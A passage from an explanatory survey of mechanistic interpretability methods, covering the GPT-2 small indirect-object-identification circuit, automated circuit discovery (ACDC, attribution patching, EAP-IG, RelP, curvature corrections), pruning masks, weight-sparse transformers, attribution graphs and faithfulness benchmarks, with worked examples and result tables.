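To check for duplicates of the name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began to raise the logit for "Mary" and the negative heads weakened. The effect of one negative head, 10.7, changed sign. They added the eight strongest new contributors to the circuit as backup name movers. Four of these resemble ordinary name movers, but the rest vary, and one normally favors "John". They suspect the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network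 and so encourages it to develop substitutes, but they did not test this.

In the order in which the model runs them, the 26 heads are:

| Class | Heads | Gathers at | Attends mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | marks "went" as the word after "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | signals where the name occurred before |
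| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | compensates if the name movers are missing |

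This circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference when every other head is mean-ablated. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, as this account holds, then repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one on 0.7% of the original prompts, and on 23.4% after a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was inserted. Repeating "John" instead lowered the share to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

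The circuit covers only the attention heads, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks in place. Removing the first MLP block, or all the later ones together, makes the model prefer the wrong name, though removing any single later block does little. The researchers also ran out of time to check how the duplicate-token heads detect a match. An early look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, showed that some of the heads that directly affect its output don't attend to either name, so the same explanation may not hold there.

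### What the analyst chooses before searching

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that researchers who find circuits by hand follow a similar routine. They choose a behaviour, prompts that elicit it, and a metric. They then divide the model into units and patch repeatedly to remove whatever they can. Only the patching is easy to automate, and the earlier choices partly determine what a search can find.

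The prompts define the behaviour. Wang and colleagues generated theirs from 15 templates, using single-token names so that positions line up across sentences. The corrupted inputs determine which information the search can detect. Wang and colleagues changed all the names. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) replaced only the second "John" with a third name. This leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely, whereas the corrupted inputs in the TransformerLens patches reversed the right answer.

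The metric used to find a circuit also affects what the circuit explains. On the IOI task, GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80%, presumably because any other next word counts as a mistake, not just the wrong name. A circuit found with the logit difference explains how the model chooses between the names, but it doesn't necessarily explain why the model sometimes predicts another word, such as "the".

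Units can be heads and MLP blocks, single neurons, or any of these at a particular position, and finer units make the search much larger. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when each head's queries, keys and values are counted separately. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) reports over 79,000 for Gemma-2-2B, a small model by current standards. Finally, the analyst needs a threshold for what counts as important. Wang and colleagues used an effect of 2% as their cut-off for backup heads, which they call arbitrary. Sun warns that the resulting circuit can depend heavily on both the metric and the threshold.

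### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit Discovery, or ACDC. It usually measures damage by the KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and those of the current subgraph, which is 0 if the two are identical.

1. Begin with the whole graph, and order its nodes from output to input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time.
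3. Remove the edge provisionally, by giving the receiving node the sender's activation from the corrupted prompt. Every edge removed earlier stays corrupted too.
4. Run the model. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Continue until every node has had its turn. The remaining edges are the circuit.

For example, suppose τ is 0.01 and the divergence so far is 0.050. An edge is removed if its removal raises the divergence to 0.056, but kept if its removal would raise it to 0.080. The threshold limits the increase from each removal but not the total, so many small increases can add up.

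ACDC needs no backward passes (reverse runs through the network that compute gradients), but it needs a separate forward pass for every edge (*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, 2024). GPT-2 small requires about 32,000 forward passes, each covering all the prompts. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, and each pass also takes longer in a bigger model.

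Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC against circuits that people had already found. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the published circuit, and ACDC found all five of that circuit's component types. Across several tasks, it was competitive with two pruning methods, one of which learns a mask over the model's parts.

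ACDC was also fragile. On two tiny transformers with known algorithms, it did badly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros, although Wang and colleagues had found zero ablation noisier. On the IOI task, it missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference, probably because these heads lower that score, so removing them doesn't look like damage. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues also caution that the published circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones, so agreement with them is an imperfect test.

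### Scoring every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids testing edges separately. It applies Nanda's attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient, to every edge in the graph. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned this into a search method. For an edge from node u to node v,

score = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

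where z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇_v L is the gradient of the metric with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. If corruption changes u's output by (0.5, −1) and the gradient is (2, 0.3), the predicted change in the metric is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7.

Two forward passes give all the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradient at every node, so three passes are enough to score all 32,491 edges. The analyst then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k, so edges that lower the metric, such as those from negative name movers, can stay in the circuit.

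Syed and colleagues found that EAP matched published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. As they recognize, this wasn't because its estimates were accurate. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. The scores can still rank edges usefully if the important edges stand out from thousands of irrelevant ones. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most of the edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone.

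### Where the gradient goes wrong

A gradient gives the slope at one point, but a patch can move an activation far from that point. If the metric is min(a, 1), for example, it rises with a until a reaches 1 and is flat after that. Patching from a clean activation of 2 to a corrupted one of 0 changes the metric by −1. But the slope at 2 is 0, so EAP estimates a change of (0 − 2) × 0 = 0 and would discard an edge that the whole result depends on. Patching from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 and the estimate is 2, twice the true change. Syed and colleagues found the same kind of curve behind their worst overestimates.

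EAP can't use KL divergence because this failure would then affect every edge. On the clean prompt, the unpatched model's divergence from itself is 0, the lowest possible value, so the slope is 0 for each edge.

Hanna and colleagues solve this with integrated gradients, an older technique for scoring input words. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at m points between the corrupted and clean inputs:

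score = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∇_v L(s′ + (k/m)(s − s′))

Here s and s′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and k runs from 1 to m. In the example, the slope is 1 for the half of the path below a = 1 and 0 for the other half. The average is 0.5, and 0.5 × (−2) = −1, which is correct. With a finite number of steps the answer is approximate. Five evenly spaced points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 have an average slope of 0.4, which gives −0.8. (In a real model, the embeddings move in a straight line but the activations inside may not.)

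Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so EAP-IG needs about five times as many passes as EAP. They compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small by running each circuit alone and measuring how much of the gap between the model's clean and corrupted scores it preserved. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits preserved nothing until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP underestimated the importance of the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block. EAP-IG ranked that edge highly. When the task was to name the country for a given capital, EAP-IG's circuits preserved at least 0.2 more of the gap than EAP's at every size. But on the IOI task, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits built from true patching effects quickly passed 0.8.

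The improvement comes from EAP-IG doing better than EAP at the very top of the ranking, where a small circuit gets its edges. EAP-IG's total error wasn't consistently lower than EAP's, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with the true one.

Like EAP, relevance patching (RelP; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes little compute, but it changes what passes backwards through the network. It multiplies the change in activation by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the parts that contributed to it, layer by layer. In practice this is an ordinary backward pass that treats certain quantities as constants. For instance, the nonlinear function in GPT-2's MLP blocks multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1. A gradient includes the effect of x on that factor, but RelP holds the factor fixed. It also holds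 fixed the number by which layer normalisation divides.

For min(a, 1), this rule replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input, which is 1/2 at a = 2. The estimate is then 0.5 × (−2) = −1, which is again correct. But if the corrupted activation were 1 instead of 0, the metric wouldn't change, and the estimate would be −0.5. The rule therefore avoids the flat-slope problem but isn't exact in general.

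Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with true activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. These are the correlations for four of them, with the score from attribution patching before the arrow and RelP's after it:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
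| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP did better than the plain gradient everywhere except on GPT-2 small's attention outputs, where the gradient was already accurate. The largest gains were on MLP outputs. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP reached only 0.55 to 0.62, so it may need further work for bigger models. RelP also requires choosing suitable rules for each architecture.

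The automated methods compare as follows, with costs for one pair of prompts:

| Method | Passes | Estimate in the example (true change −1) |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | one forward per edge | −1 |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0 |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | about 6 forward, 5 backward | −0.8 |
| RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward | −1 |

EAP-IG and RelP differ in the circuits they find as well as in the compute they need. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran both methods on six tasks in models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23.

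### Correcting the estimate

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examine when attribution patching errs and by how much. Write δ for the change in a component's activation, g for the gradient and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Then

true effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a swap using only g · δ, the gradient times the change in activation. Zhang and Wang add the curvature term, ½ δᵀHδ. They compute the product of the Hessian H and δ with one more backward pass, without computing the enormous full matrix. For example, if the metric is a² and a goes from 1 to 3, the true change is 8. The gradient term gives 2 × 2 = 4 and the curvature term adds ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, for a total of 8.

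The curvature that matters comes mostly from how the rest of the network responds, rather than from the component itself. In three families of models, the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron's own nonlinearity, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). This is why earlier repairs that addressed only the component didn't work well.

The correction fails in the min(a, 1) example, since the curvature at a = 2 is 0 as well. For large patches, Zhang and Wang therefore divide the change into K smaller steps and correct each one. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

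| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

On the IOI task, the correction nearly removed the error in two models. In Pythia-410M, a single correction made the estimate much worse because the patches were too large for it, and using five steps was only slightly better than the plain estimate. On factual recall, most of the error remained.

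Errors of this size can change which heads end up in a circuit. Head 4.11, one of the previous-token heads in the IOI circuit, has the seventh-largest true effect in GPT-2 small. Attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th, so it would be missing from a list of the top 20 heads. The correction moves it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the plain estimate, to decide which estimates need correcting. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 40% of components. These included 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, correcting only the heads flagged at a lower cut-off of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

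The main weakness of this approach is the amount of computation it needs. Attribution patching handles all components in one backward pass, but the correction takes two backward passes for each head, or ten with five steps. Actually patching a head takes one forward pass, so for whole heads the correction seems to need more computation than measuring the effect directly. Zhang and Wang compare its computation only with that of other gradient methods.

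Zhang, Zheng and Wang's next method, in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), uses real measurements. They found that on a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components, take the median error, and add it to every estimate they haven't checked. If the sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, they raise each unchecked estimate by 0.02, and the extreme error doesn't affect the correction. They use their remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates. On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using every patch on the largest estimates.

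Errors also recur across prompts of the same task, so measurements on a few prompts can correct the estimate of a component's average effect on many others. This reduced the error in the averages by 75% to 79% for factual recall in two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The curvature correction achieved a much smaller gain on factual recall, although the two papers used different models and measures.

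Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect estimates of each part's separate effect don't guarantee a working circuit. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, two parts are interchangeable, so each has a true effect of 0 when tested alone. A method that scores parts separately would discard both and lose the behaviour. ACDC would discard whichever part it tested first and keep the other, because the behaviour would then depend on it. The resulting circuit would work but contain only half of the mechanism, and the order of the search would determine which half.

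## Pruning a model down to the parts a behaviour needs

Another way to find a circuit is to let gradient descent choose all of its parts together. Researchers freeze the model's weights and attach a gate, a number between 0 and 1, to every weight, neuron, head or edge. A gate of 1 leaves its part alone, and a gate of 0 ablates it. Training then adjusts only the gates, to minimise

loss = mismatch between masked model and target + λ · (share of gates that are open)

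A larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork. Because the gates train together, a mask probably won't discard both of two interchangeable parts. But like ACDC, it will tend to keep only one, since keeping both increases the penalty.

### From soft gates to 0 or 1

A gate that could only be 0 or 1 would give gradient descent no useful gradient. Training therefore uses intermediate values, which have to become 0 or 1 by the end. *NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023), a software library for this kind of analysis, offers two ways to do this.

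Hard-concrete masking makes the gates random during training. Each gate has a trainable number θ, and every training step sets the gate as follows.

1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = σ((log(u / (1 − u)) + θ) / β). Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant.
3. Stretch the range by computing 1.2s − 0.1.
4. Replace any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1.

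The gate is 0.5 when s is 0.5, but exactly 0 when s is 0.05 and exactly 1 when s is 0.95. The penalty uses the probability that the gate is above 0, which changes smoothly with θ. With β = 2/3, that probability is 83% when θ is 0 and 3% when θ is −5. After training, the researcher rounds any gates still between 0 and 1 to one of those values.

Continuous sparsification involves no randomness. Each gate is σ(m/T), where m is trainable and the temperature T falls throughout training, which makes the sigmoid steeper. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) divide T by 1.001 at every step. If T starts at 1, a gate with m = 0.02 starts at 0.505, and after 5,000 steps the same m gives 0.95. They stop when the number of gates between 0.1 and 0.9 is less than 1% of the number above 0.9, so rounding the gates to 0 or 1 hardly changes the result.

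### Subnetwork probing

Researchers often test what a model knows by training a small classifier, called a probe, on its activations. If the probe can identify nouns, the activations presumably contain information about parts of speech. But the probe might have learned the task by itself. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, replaced it with a learned mask over BERT's neurons and a simple output layer. To see how much the method could learn without BERT's help, they also applied it to a BERT whose layers they had reset to random weights, and to one whose word embeddings were random too. These are the scores, with those of an ordinary MLP probe for comparison:

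| Task | Method | Trained BERT | Random layers | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | MLP probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Grammatical dependencies | Mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | MLP probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | Mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | MLP probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

The mask did better than the probe on the trained model in all three tasks. Cao and colleagues also say that the mask is less able to learn a task by itself, but the table clearly supports this only for named entity recognition with all weights random. In the other random-model comparisons, the two methods score within about three points of each other.

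The random models are more useful for interpreting the mask's own scores. The score of 93.4 for parts of speech is limited evidence of grammatical knowledge, since pruning random layers gives 87.5 because a word's embedding contains a lot of information about its part of speech. For dependencies, the trained layers add 33 points. In the trained model, the subnetworks moved to later layers as the tasks went from parts of speech to dependencies to names, while in the model with random layers they were spread evenly.

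Cao and colleagues trained the masks on the correct labels, so a high score shows that BERT's weights can be cut down to a subnetwork that does the task, but not that the intact BERT uses that subnetwork. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of image transformers, also warns that a circuit trained on labels instead of the model's own decisions can follow rules that the model doesn't use.

### Edge Pruning

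Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, train their masks to match the model's own output probabilities, as measured by KL divergence. They put the gates on edges, so the input to node i is

input_i = Σ_j [ z_ji y_j + (1 − z_ji) ỹ_j ]

where y_j is the output of an earlier node j, ỹ_j is its output on a corrupted prompt, and z_ji is the gate. With a gate of 0.25, the node receives a quarter of the clean output and three quarters of the corrupted one. Since every node can receive a different mixture, the nodes no longer share one residual stream. The program has to store each earlier output separately, which takes more memory.

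Pruning with edge gates alone had trouble producing very small circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore gave each node a gate that can remove all its outgoing edges at once. They also replaced the fixed λ with a penalty for missing a target size, and lowered the target during training.

They compared the method with ACDC and EAP on four tasks in GPT-2 small, using separate sentences for finding and testing the circuits. On the two simplest, an IOI task with a single template and a choice between "he" and "she", Edge Pruning had only a small advantage in matching the model. It did much better on the greater-than task and on IOI sentences from 30 templates. These are the results for the varied IOI sentences, when each method removed 96.6% of the edges:

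| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | too slow to run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a KL divergence of about 0.69, so only Edge Pruning's circuits were useful at this size. Edge Pruning also perfectly recovered the known circuits of two small transformers compiled from short programs. But the comparison used plain EAP, not EAP-IG.

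Bhaskar and colleagues then pruned CodeLlama-13B, a model with about 3.9 million edges and more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They found one circuit using prompts with an instruction and another using prompts with three worked examples, then tested both circuits on both kinds of prompt:

| | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
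|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

The shared edges make up 62.7% of the smaller circuit, and Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model uses much the same mechanism for both prompts. The Jaccard overlap is only 0.35, though still far above chance, and each circuit loses accuracy on the other's prompts. The mechanism itself is also unknown. The researchers could interpret only a small region, in which they hypothesise that one head attends from "and" or "or" to the operand before it and a later head builds on the result. Each run took 32 high-end GPUs about 35 hours.

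*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) speeds up Edge Pruning by running EAP first. EAP discards edges with very low scores, and the remaining scores set the starting values of Edge Pruning's gates. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with about 94% of edges removed, this took 1,579 seconds instead of 2,921. The circuits were nearly as good, with a logit difference of 3.42 compared with 3.48.

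The hybrid also kept all four S-inhibition heads, some of which EAP alone dropped. These heads work by influencing the name movers, so their individual scores are low. A lenient threshold keeps them until the stage that evaluates edges together, but it presumably can't keep an important edge that EAP wrongly scores at zero. Gu and colleagues tested only this one task and model.

### Finding a function or building one

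A mask over all of GPT-2 small's weights, excluding the embeddings, has about 85 million gates. Choosing which weights to keep is a powerful kind of training. Cao and colleagues mention earlier work that taught a trained image model new tasks just by masking its weights. A search can therefore build a function that the original model never computed, and the resulting subnetwork will still pass the test of doing the task alone. Wen and colleagues' pruning theorem shows that even a random network is enough for this in principle. The obvious control is to prune a randomly initialised network in the same way and measure how much worse the result is.

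Chang and Bergen's bigram subnetworks are a good test of this worry, because they were trained to do something the full model doesn't do. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current token alone. After "New" it might favour "York", whatever came earlier. Chang and Bergen trained masks to reproduce these predictions in Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to a billion parameters. They judged the match by surprisal, the negative log-probability of each token. The full Pythia 1B's surprisals correlated at 0.63 with a bigram model's. The surprisals of a subnetwork containing 0.17% of its parameters, not counting embeddings, correlated at 0.96.

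Most of the subnetwork lies in the MLP blocks, especially in the first layer. Removing it from the full model made predictions drastically worse, and the model just repeated one common token. Removing a random subnetwork of the same size, with the same distribution over layers and matrices, had almost no effect. Chang and Bergen also trained a separate mask to imitate the full model. The new mask kept 0.93% of the parameters, including 38% of those in the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance.

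These results are good evidence that the mask selected important weights. They don't quite show that the full model makes bigram predictions internally, and Chang and Bergen don't claim that it does. The subnetwork can make bigram predictions on its own, but the full model needs it for ordinary predictions, which are a different behaviour. The random subnetworks also weren't matched for weight size, so part of the damage may come from the mask selecting large weights.

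The random models give a mixed answer. These are the correlations with bigram surprisals when there was no penalty on the number of gates:

| Model | Trained | Fully random | Random layers, trained embeddings | Trained embeddings, no layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.964 | 0.787 | 0.965 | 0.305 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.986 | 0.628 |
| GPT-2 small (retrained) | 0.987 | 0.759 | 0.974 | 0.680 |

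With trained embeddings, pruning random layers works almost as well as pruning trained ones. A high correlation alone is not evidence that the trained layers contain a bigram mechanism, because the search can build one from random numbers. However, with no penalty, the masks keep roughly half of the parameters, so the comparison doesn't show whether random layers with trained embeddings also contain a bigram subnetwork as small as 0.17%.

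### How many components does one prediction need?

A mask usually has to work for a whole set of prompts. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) instead counts the components behind single predictions, mostly in a newly trained model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. The model has 46,080 components, each of which is one neuron or one channel of an attention head.

The number of components needed depends heavily on how one treats contributions that cancel. Suppose six components contribute 6, 5, 4, 3, −4 and −8 to a token's logit, for a net contribution of 6. Reaching 90% of the net contribution takes one component, 90% of the positive contributions takes four, and 90% of the total with signs ignored takes five. In the real model, the median counts were 53, 11,974 and 23,971, respectively.

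Oskin argues that 53 is the right figure and that most of the opposing contributions come from keeping the residual stream organised, not from a rival circuit. But a small count is partly a result of the arithmetic, because the largest contributions only have to add up to what remains after much cancelling. Interventions are better evidence. Removing the 13 components with the largest contributions typically changed the predicted token, while removing 13 at random rarely did.

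Oskin also searched for small sets of components that are enough to reproduce a model's prediction. At the position making the prediction, the search zeroes every component outside the set, lets those inside it recompute, and checks whether the model still gives the same token. The median set had 8 components. In twelve models from other developers, with up to 7 billion parameters, the sets had between 2 and 16. Eight components chosen at random never reproduced the token in 115 predictions, and the eight with the largest contributions reproduced it in only 7% of predictions.

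The eight components are far from the whole mechanism, because all other positions in the text compute normally. The search also checks every step against the known answer, and there are about 5 × 10³² ways to choose 8 components out of 46,080, so the failure of random sets is weak evidence about what a search could build. Oskin does offer some evidence that the search has limits, since failed searches added 489 components on average without producing the token. Searching for sets that produce a wrong token would be a more direct control.

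### Training a model to be sparse

Researchers can also train a model so that it has fewer connections to analyse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. They then used learned masks to find circuits for 20 simple tasks in Python code. The nodes of these circuits are single neurons and channels, and the edges are single nonzero weights.

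The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same overall loss on Python code. One sparse model's circuit, which determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark, has just 12 nodes and 9 edges.

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
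2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second one's as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is a constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
4. The copied value raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The intact model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for their explanation than finding a small circuit with a low loss, because they predicted a failure that they had not used to find the circuit.

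Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the leading models. Widening the models improves the trade-off between ability and interpretability, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. As a possible workaround, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and mapping the change across made the dense model more likely to write the other mark. They describe this work as preliminary.

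Pruning an ordinary model after training doesn't seem to give the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, the circuits in pruned image transformers had fewer weights only because the whole models had fewer, and they included at least as large a share of the remaining weights as circuits in the unpruned models did of theirs. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that an automated method could describe up to 20–30% of the high-impact nonzero weights in models trained to be sparse, compared with 0–3% in dense ones.

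Even in sparse models, a pruning mask can create a behaviour that the original model lacks. The blog post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a nonsense task in which the model must follow a clause about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". Pruning a sparse model down to about 30 nodes gave over 95% accuracy on this task. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was only slightly harder to build a circuit for.

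Pruning also changed what some nodes do. In the original model, one head attends from the last word to the person's name. In the pruned model, the same head attends equally to every word, and this produces the right answer only because the surviving value channels are nearly inactive except at names. Another node identifies questions in the pruned model but not in the original. Layer normalisation may be one cause. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales it back up, so a few weak contributions can determine the answer. When the experimenter fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits had to be much larger to perform as well.

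These experiments used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. According to the post, mean ablation might have given more faithful but larger circuits, with about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. The criticism therefore applies more to the pruning method than to training sparse models.

### Graphs of learned features

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, use learned features as their units instead of neurons or heads. They rely on a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of all later layers. Researchers substitute the transcoder for the MLP blocks to get a replacement model. For a given prompt, they then draw a graph of the active features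 and how strongly each one affects the others and the output, and prune the features that matter little.

The graphs work on large commercial models, but they leave out a good deal. They take the attention weights as given, a limitation that Kamath and colleagues tried to address, and they use error terms to represent whatever the features fail to reproduce. According to Gao and colleagues, the connections between features are also noisy when measured over all inputs, so a clean graph describes only one prompt.

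Pruning the features to a readable number loses more. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, kept the most important features for each IOI prompt and measured the share of the logit difference that those features recovered. With their best method, 50 features recovered 0.30 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.34 in Gemma 2 2B, and 200 features recovered 0.43 and 0.55. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads recovered 0.87 in GPT-2 small, though with all the MLP blocks in place.

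Part of the difficulty is that some features matter only in combination. Chen and colleagues measure this as

synergy(a, b) = effect(a and b together) − effect(a) − effect(b)

If an output needs two features together, each alone has an effect of 0 and the pair has an effect of 1, so their synergy is 1. The method uses synergy to keep features that would otherwise fall just below the cutoff. This helped when it could keep only 50 features, but made almost no difference when it could keep 200.

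A replacement model can also give the right output through different steps from the original model's. Suppose one layer of the original identifies Lyon as being in France, and a later layer identifies Paris as the capital of France. Because the transcoder's features can write directly to later layers, a single "Lyon" feature could produce "Paris" without the step through France. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this shortcut in a toy model with a known mechanism, where the transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. Learned features may not always be necessary, either. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features.

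### Comparing the methods

Most of these studies used their own tasks, comparison methods and circuit sizes. To allow a fairer comparison, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025. Its circuit track runs extraction methods on shared tasks, such as IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. It scores circuits of many sizes by f, the share of the gap between corrupted and intact performance that each circuit recovers.

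The benchmark computes two scores from these measurements. The first is the average of f over the range of sizes, which is higher for circuits that perform well. The second is the average distance between f and 1, which is lower for circuits that behave like the model. The two scores can rank circuits differently when a circuit leaves out parts that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers. A circuit with f = 1.3 does very well on the first score but is 0.3 away from the model on the second.

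Gradient-based attribution and learned masks performed best, with EAP-IG among the strongest methods, so Edge Pruning's large lead over plain EAP doesn't mean that masks beat gradients in general. EAP-IG also needs only about a dozen passes, while a mask needs thousands of training steps. For ordinary language models, though, both scores come from running a circuit with everything else ablated, so a subnetwork the search has built can score as well as one the model really uses.

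## Does the circuit reproduce what the model does, including its mistakes?

Researchers usually judge a circuit by how much of the model's performance it recovers when they ablate everything else, as the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark does. Write L(M) for the model's average logit difference over many prompts, L(C) for the circuit's, and L(∅) for the average with every part ablated (the "empty" circuit). The usual faithfulness score is

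F = (L(C) − L(∅)) / (L(M) − L(∅))

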